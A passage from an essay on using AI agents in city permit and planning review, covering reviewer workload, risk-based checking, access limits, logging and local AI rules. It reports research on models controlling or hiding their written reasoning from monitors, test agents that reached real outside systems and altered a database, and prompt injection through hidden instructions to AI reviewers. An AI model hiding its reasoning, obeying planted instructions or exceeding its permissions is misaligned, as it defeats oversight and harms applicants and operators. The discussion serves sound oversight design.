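Green also argues that it is contradictory to let software inform a decision but not determine it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. If a score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the judge's independence is a weaker safeguard than the court assumed. This is a good criticism of the ruling, but advice can be useful without determining the decision. Software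 that flags a missing survey changes what a planner looks at, and the planner can still find that the project doesn't need one.

Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Much of a permit reviewer's work is easier because the reviewer can compare the distance on the drawing with the setback in the code. Green's argument is therefore stronger against an agent that scores applicants for emergency housing than against one that checks plans for house extensions. The SCHUFA ruling has since narrowed the loophole around "solely", but it doesn't help a clerk find errors.

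Green would keep human reviewers. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, it should justify the choice in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get approval after public review. For a permit office, the evidence could be the share of planted errors that its clerks catch. These requirements would be excessive for an agent that formats meeting minutes, but reasonable for one that refuses people housing.

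He also thinks some designs could help reviewers do better, such as having them make a preliminary decision before they see the software's answer. The physicians who used CORA did this, so they may have resisted its errors better than a clerk who opens a file already marked "refuse" would.

### Three reviewers and 300 outputs

Suppose a city's agents produce 300 outputs a day, and three reviewers have six hours each to check them. That gives the reviewers 3.6 minutes per output. If 2% of the outputs are wrong and the reviewers catch 60% of those, they miss on average 2.4 of the day's six errors, or about 600 errors over 250 working days.

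Giving every output the 25-minute check from the earlier permit example would take 125 hours and 21 reviewers a day. The city could instead divide its reviewers' time according to risk. Suppose 60 of the outputs are high-risk, because they are refusals or would be hard to reverse, and contain four of the six errors. The reviewers spend 15 minutes on each and catch 90% of the errors. They use the remaining three hours to check 30 of the other 240 outputs, chosen at random, for six minutes each, and catch 80% of the errors in that sample. A missed high-risk error costs someone $5,000, and a missed low-risk error costs $100.

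| Each day | Equal time for every output | Time according to risk |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk errors missed | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Low-risk errors missed | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| All errors missed | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Cost of missed errors | $8,080 | $2,180 |

The number of missed errors hardly changes, but their cost falls by almost three-quarters. All the rates and costs are invented, and the result depends heavily on how the outputs are sorted. If the 60 outputs that get the most attention contain no more errors than average, the reviewers miss about 4.4 errors a day, nearly twice as many as before. An agent shouldn't choose the 60 by its own confidence, since it may be most confident where it is wrong. A written rule such as "every refusal, and every approval that involves a retaining wall" is cruder but less vulnerable to this problem.

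The random sample is also an audit. In a month of 20 working days, the reviewers would check 600 low-risk outputs and find about four of the roughly five errors these should contain. If they found twelve, they would have good reason to suspect that something had changed, perhaps because the vendor had updated the model.

But 210 outputs a day now take effect without anybody reading them, so for those the city has moved from approving the agent's work to letting it act alone. That may be sensible for fence permits and meeting notices, but the council should decide it openly. Under equal review, the city could claim that a person had checked everything, even though 3.6 minutes is too little time to check a long report well.

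### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This seems ideal to review. If an agent writes "the rear setback is 20 feet, the extension is 12 feet from the boundary, so refuse", a clerk who knows the rule can see the mistake at once.

A model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its answer. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when told to. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

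OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that models that predict text better after initial training can also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning can make it easier for a model to control its written reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more capable.

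AISI's tests of control over reasoning used explicit instructions, which a permit agent wouldn't normally get. A more ordinary problem for a planning office is that a model may work out the setback without writing down the number it used, so the clerk can't check that step. A mistake in the written reasoning is therefore a good reason to reject an output, but finding no mistakes is a much weaker reason to accept one, so the clerk still has to compare the result with the code and the drawing.

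An AI agent's written reasoning is still worth saving when a vendor provides it, but a city's review process should be able to work without it. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, concludes that existing oversight techniques largely work well for today's systems but depend on conditions that are likely to weaken.

### More checking and less practice

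Deelstra, who writes about urban development in the Netherlands, argues that delegation shifts work rather than eliminating it. Finding a precedent or drafting a variant takes little effort, so an office produces more of them, and someone has to verify and defend each one.

Whether this cancels out the savings depends on how many outputs a manager expects. Suppose a planner writes four staff reports a week at eight hours each. With an agent drafting, a proper check takes three hours, so the planner could finish ten reports in the same 32 hours. But if the manager sees drafts appear in minutes and asks for twenty, each gets only 1.6 hours of checking, about half of what it needs. Checking also isn't always quicker than doing the work, because finding an omission can mean repeating much of the research.

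Checking is also tiring. Deelstra cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy BCG of 1,488 full-time US workers, in which those who oversaw several AI agents were most at risk of acute mental fatigue. Using AI to replace separate tasks didn't carry the same risk. The survey suggests that six hours of review a day, as in the example above, may be optimistic. However, it wasn't about planners, and people who oversee more agents may also have harder jobs, which could explain some of their fatigue.

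Reviewers may also lose the skills they need over time. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find precancerous growths. Doctors found such growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The researchers didn't assign the AI at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. In *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, an early interview study, most physicians didn't fear losing their autonomy, but loss of skill was among the risks that emerged.

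Deelstra worries more about junior planners, who may never develop the skills that experienced planners already have. Junior planners have traditionally learned by sorting hundreds of public comments and building spreadsheets cell by cell. Someone who has never calculated a lot's buildable area may not notice that an agent forgot to subtract the road strip. Planners still learned to judge a site after spreadsheets and mapping software replaced work by hand, but Deelstra argues that AI is replacing many more of these tasks at once. Nobody has yet shown that this makes planners worse, and it would take years to find out.

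His remedy is for junior planners to analyse one part of a file by hand before they see the agent's version, then compare the two. This is close to the preliminary decision that Green recommends, so the same exercise could train new staff and catch errors. It takes time that a department under pressure will want for other work, and a city that trains its juniors well may lose them to a neighbouring city that doesn't. A department could limit the exercise to one file in ten, but it would have to protect the time for it when applications pile up.

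## Limits on access, independent checks and public records

A tired or hurried reviewer will miss some errors, so a city also needs safeguards that work when nobody notices a mistake in time. The most basic safeguard is to limit what the agent can do.

### What an agent can reach

Permissions are limits that the surrounding software enforces, whatever text the model produces. If a permit-checking agent's account can only open one application and save one draft report, the agent can't change another applicant's record, even if it makes a serious mistake. An instruction such as "do not edit other files" gives much weaker protection, because the model may not follow it.

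In 2026, several AI companies found that their agents had more access than the companies had realised. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that agents under test had reached real outside systems, according to Planetizen. A Meta model altered a website's database. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models had been told the test environment was offline, but it was connected to the internet by mistake.

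Anthropic found these three cases among 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* explains that the models were doing security exercises in which their task was to break into a fictional system, so a city can't apply that rate to its own agents. A permit agent has a much tamer task, but a city can easily make the same mistake about what its agent can access.

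An agent that sorts a planning department's mailbox only needs to read messages and label them. If its account can also send email, it could wrongly tell a homeowner that the city has approved her extension, and she might start building. An agent with editing rights to a whole permit database could change hundreds of records before anyone noticed. Narrow permissions limit the damage a wrong answer can do, though they don't make the agent's answers more accurate. Setting them mostly takes staff time, because someone has to work out what each task needs and check again after every update, which makes it tempting to grant broad access once instead.

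Limiting an agent's permissions also helps protect against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a document. An LLM receives the city's instructions and the applicant's documents as one stream of text and can't reliably tell which parts to obey, so it may follow an instruction in an application to mark the file complete. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them, and some permit applicants have far more money at stake than researchers do. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never fully eliminate this weakness. An agent that reads outsiders' documents should therefore not be able to issue an approval or send out other people's data by itself.

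### Checks that don't repeat the model's mistakes

In a trial that doesn't affect decisions, the agent processes real applications while staff decide them as before, and someone compares the results. Seattle's test of CivCheck was similar. Such a trial quickly reveals frequent errors, such as applying an outdated parking rule, but finding rare ones takes a large sample. If an agent makes a serious error in 1% of applications, a trial of 300 still has a 5% chance of finding none. Honolulu handles about 300 building permits a week, but a town that handles 300 a year would need the whole year, and the vendor might replace the model before the trial ended.

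Staff have to do all their normal work during the trial, plus the comparison. The trial also can't show how well they will work with the agent later, because they don't see the agent's answers during the trial and so can't be misled by them.

Rule-based checks use ordinary software to compare the model's output with fixed facts. CivCheck, which mostly agreed with Seattle's reviewers, works this way, and a similar program could have caught Kingsland's nonexistent zoning district. Such a program also can't follow instructions planted in the text it checks. But someone has to turn each rule into software and update it when the council changes the rule. This is practical for a rule about fence height, but not for one about whether a building suits the character of its street.

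If the agent reads a 9-foot setback as 19 feet, a check of that figure against a 10-foot minimum will pass a setback that is too short. Catching the error takes a source that doesn't rely on the agent's model, such as a surveyor's figures, the parcel database or a planner's own measurement. Parcel databases also contain errors, since many counties drew their maps to collect taxes and not to locate boundaries exactly. A planner should therefore decide which figure is right when the agent and the other source disagree.

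### Undoing, recording and reporting mistakes

A city can reverse many mistakes if it keeps the old version of every record, holds outgoing emails for an hour and delays approvals until the next morning. The delays inconvenience applicants little and give the other checks time to run. These measures help much less once somebody has acted on a mistake. Planetizen reports that in one of the Anthropic incidents, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems before it was removed an hour later. Similarly, a city can't restore a tree that a homeowner cut down after a mistaken approval, even if it can restore the permit record in seconds.

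Logs let people find an error and trace its cause. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified all three incidents by July 24, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had existed for about three months before anyone recognised it. Reading logs takes more work than storing them, so a city needs software that flags unusual actions, such as an agent opening a file outside its queue, and an employee whose job includes following up.

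Outsiders may notice a problem with an agent before the organisation running it does. Hugging Face, an AI platform, detected a break-in by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible. In a city, the first to notice will often be an applicant, who needs a way to reach someone with the power to stop the agent.

Vendors may also prefer not to report incidents. According to *谷歌承认其AI模型在安全测试中侵入三家公司系统* (Wu, 2026), a Xinhua report that cites the *Wall Street Journal*, Google knew about its incident by late July but didn't disclose it until reporters asked. Google said public disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it found it was in real companies' systems. If a city's contract requires reports only of actual harm, its vendor could stay silent about a near miss in the permit database for the same reason. The contract should require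 the vendor to report any action outside the agent's permissions.

Public incident registers can warn a city about problems elsewhere, but some of their entries need checking. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) mentions a temporary halt in AI training, whereas Mexico Business News reports a halt in cybersecurity evaluations. Both could be true, but a city should look up the original disclosure before relying on either.

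An outside audit can show whether departments use their safeguards. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Controller's Office, 2025) examined compliance with a 2019 law that covers surveillance tools but not LLM agents specifically. Departments had until December 2019 to propose policies for the tools they already used. In October 2025, 31 of those tools, including 22 police tools, still lacked an approved policy, and the city had assigned nobody to monitor compliance.

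The auditors also criticised the law for requiring the same approval process for every tool, however low its risk. In San José, only high-risk uses need the council's approval. The audit took a team of five, and they could only recommend changes. But departments had little reason to publicise these gaps themselves.

Suspending a system limits the harm from a fault that nobody understands yet. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it detected possible internet access, whereas New York left its faulty MyCity chatbot online for nearly two years. A city can stop an agent quickly only if it has another way to do the work. In Honolulu, suspending CivCheck would block most home applications unless the department waived its own rule.

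### Local rules and compliance

Some US cities are writing these safeguards into local rules, but several of the best-known examples are only drafts or requests. Cortez (2026) reported in *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use* that councillors in Somerville, Massachusetts, had introduced a draft ordinance that would ban AI-written police reports and automated housing decisions. The effect of the housing ban will depend on what counts as "automated", as with Article 22 of the GDPR. iBerkshires' *North Adams Looks to Regulate AI Use in Public Systems* reports that North Adams, also in Massachusetts, is considering a draft that its council president adapted from other communities' ordinances and calls a starting point.

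Atlanta's council passed a resolution in June 2026 after one member, Kelsea Bond, noticed strange images on the city's social media pages. Bond thinks the city should disclose its use of AI. Abusaid (2026), in *‘AI slop’ resolution seeks to reel in city’s use of artificial intelligence*, reports that the council called for prioritising "human-created visual media". A resolution like this expresses the council's wishes and carries no penalty.

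Even a duty to disclose AI use might not have covered all the images. The city said it had used AI for one but got other suspicious ones from a stock photo library, and staff can't label an image as AI-generated if they don't know it is. England's Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals, asks people to label any AI-generated content they submit. Quartermain objects in *Harnessing AI in planning* (2024) that full compliance is difficult because everyday office software now includes AI.

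Portland, Oregon, already has binding AI rules, and riskier tools get more review. Yet its police planned to use Microsoft Copilot after the city had explicitly prohibited it, according to OPB's *Portland considers yearlong moratorium on AI software* (2026). The council created a data and privacy office in 2025, but the office still had no director by late November 2026. Council President Jamie Dunphy has proposed pausing new AI software for about a year while the office gets started. Low-risk tools such as email sorting would be exempt.

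Portland's city council spent almost an hour on the proposed pause on December 2, according to Windowbox's *Portland City Council AM Session transcript, Dec 02, 2026* (2026). A pause would give the city time to write better rules, but a police bureau that planned to use one prohibited tool might ignore a pause too. Miller (2026) reports in *Councillors to push for tougher rule on police use of surveillance tech* that Boston's police repeatedly acquired and used surveillance tools without the council approval that a 2021 ordinance requires.

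San Francisco has a more detailed law. The city's *Administrative Code* (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2024) requires departments to answer 22 questions about each AI tool, including how accurate it is, whether anyone has tested it for bias and how much human oversight it gets. The city publishes the answers, and its Controller reports each year on which departments have complied.

Few San Francisco departments seem to have submitted information for the city's AI inventory at first. Shum Preston, a former state justice department official, wrote in an opinion piece for The Voice of San Francisco that only eight of more than 50 had done so, and that Planning and Building Inspection were not among them. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, and the City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)* (2025) describes the inventory as preliminary.

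The ordinance says that departments "shall" report, but Preston calls compliance voluntary, and the city can do little to a department that doesn't report. After someone complains, the department has 30 days to correct the omission. The chief information officer reports uncorrected cases every quarter, and the supervisors then have 60 days to schedule a hearing. It could therefore take about six months from the complaint to schedule a hearing, where the department head only has to present a plan for complying.

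The law also exempts tools used only for internal administration, as long as they don't affect people's rights or substantively change the department's decisions. Preston thinks this is probably why the inventory omits Copilot, which the city rolled out to 30,000 employees. The exemption makes sense for spellchecking, but a planner can use the same Copilot account to fix a comma and to write the reasons for refusing a permit. The city would learn about the second use only if departments reported what they use each product for.

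### Public registers and contract terms

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched public algorithm registers in September 2020. These describe some of each city's systems in ordinary language, including the data they use, how people oversee them and whom to contact. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a common format for such descriptions. It is compulsory for central government departments but optional for councils. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025, about a year after the government made the standard compulsory.

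A homeowner can learn from a register that software read her drawings, but not whether it read them correctly. Residents still seem to want disclosure. Planetizen reports that in research by PayIt, which sells payment software to governments, nearly 90% of respondents said local governments should always disclose their use of AI. Only 32% would let an AI agent handle government services for them.

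The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that San José started in 2023, tries to improve safeguards through purchasing. It publishes contract terms that cities can adapt and a fact sheet that vendors fill in to describe how they trained and tested a product. Once a city puts the terms in a contract, it can enforce them against the vendor, so they have more force than a voluntary register. But a small city may have little bargaining power, and the terms don't help when an official signs up for a free account.

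### Prompts and chat logs as public records

Public records laws in most US states cover writing about public business in any format, so they will usually cover an official's prompts and the model's answers. In *City of San Jose v. Superior Court* (2017), California's Supreme Court held that messages about public business can be public records even if an employee keeps them on a personal account. In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained the technology secretary's ChatGPT history in 2025 through a freedom of information request. Exemptions for drafts, legal advice or private information may still let a government withhold part of a log. Some governments refused requests like the one that produced the Kingsland logs.

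One objection to releasing chatbot logs is that officials will stop asking frank questions if they expect strangers to read them. Email raises the same problem, but people often share half-formed thoughts with a chatbot that they would never email to a colleague. A reasonable compromise is to keep any session that contributed to a decision for as long as the rest of the decision file, and to delete trivial sessions sooner under a published schedule.

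Logs may contain residents' private details, so someone has to check them before release. At two minutes per session, a clerk would need about 66 hours to check the 1,974 sessions in Kingsland's logs. Staff could avoid most of this work by saving each session with the ordinance or permit it concerns, so that a request about one decision doesn't require a search of three years of chats.

### A design for checking permits

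Suppose a city gets 200 applications a week for fences, sheds and home extensions. It gives an agent permission to read one application at a time, search the zoning code and save a draft. Separate, ordinary software sends notices and issues approvals, so instructions planted in an application can't make the agent issue an approval directly.

| Agent's output | Can it pass automatically? |
|---|---|
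| A document is missing | Yes, if a fixed checklist confirms it and the notice explains how to ask for a waiver |
| Approve a fence or shed | Yes, the next morning, if it passes the fixed rules, the parcel database agrees and the lot is outside flood and historic areas |
| Approve an extension | No, a planner measures the drawing |
| Refuse anything | No, a planner reaches a preliminary view from the drawings and code before seeing the agent's |
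| Any case where two sources disagree, or a document contains instructions to software | No, a planner takes over the file |

The council would have to authorise the automatic approvals openly and check that state law allows them. For every application, the city logs the submitted documents, the model's version, the prompt, the passages of code it retrieved and their dates, the result of each check, and the final decision. If a planner was involved, the log also includes the planner's name, preliminary view and any changes.

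Automatic approvals stop at once if the agent acts outside its permissions or the logging fails. If the vendor changes the model, they also stop until the new version passes a test on old applications. To catch less obvious faults, a planner checks 50 randomly chosen automatic approvals each week, and the city suspends the system if three or more are wrong.

If the normal error rate is 1%, this rule causes a false alarm about once every 72 weeks. If a fault raises the rate to 10%, the rule catches it in the first week 89% of the time. If the rate rises only to 5%, the rule catches it in the first week 46% of the time and within two weeks 71%. After a suspension, staff process everything by hand and recheck approvals issued since the last good sample.

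### Whether safeguards use up the savings

An agent can save staff time even after the time spent on checks is counted. Suppose a city receives 200 applications a week and staff spend 30 minutes on each without the agent, or 100 hours in total. With the agent, 120 applications for fences and sheds pass automatically, and planners spend 35 minutes on each of the other 80, or about 47 hours. Checking a weekly sample of 50 approvals at six minutes each takes 5 hours, and maintaining the rules, tests and logs takes another 10. The total is about 62 hours, a saving of about 38 hours a week.

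A town with 20 applications a week would lose time, because it needs only 10 hours to process them by hand. The same design would take about 16 hours, even if the town checked all 12 of its automatic approvals. On these assumptions, the city breaks even at about 48 applications a week. The numbers are invented and leave out the price of the software, but the objection is probably right for many small towns. They could share the cost of tests with their neighbours, or use an agent only to find missing documents, which needs fewer safeguards.

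Quartermain argues that skipping checks can also be expensive. If an LLM summarising public comments misses a letter that raises a new planning issue, someone may challenge the decision in court, and the case could cost more than the AI saved. If a lost case costs £50,000 and one in every 1,000 consultations leads to a lost case because of a missed letter, the average cost is £50 per consultation, which would pay for only an hour or two of a planner's time. Legal costs alone wouldn't justify rereading every comment. But the city should also count the harm its mistakes do to residents, who may have to pay to move a wall or wait months for an appeal, or it will underestimate the risk of leaving the agent unchecked.
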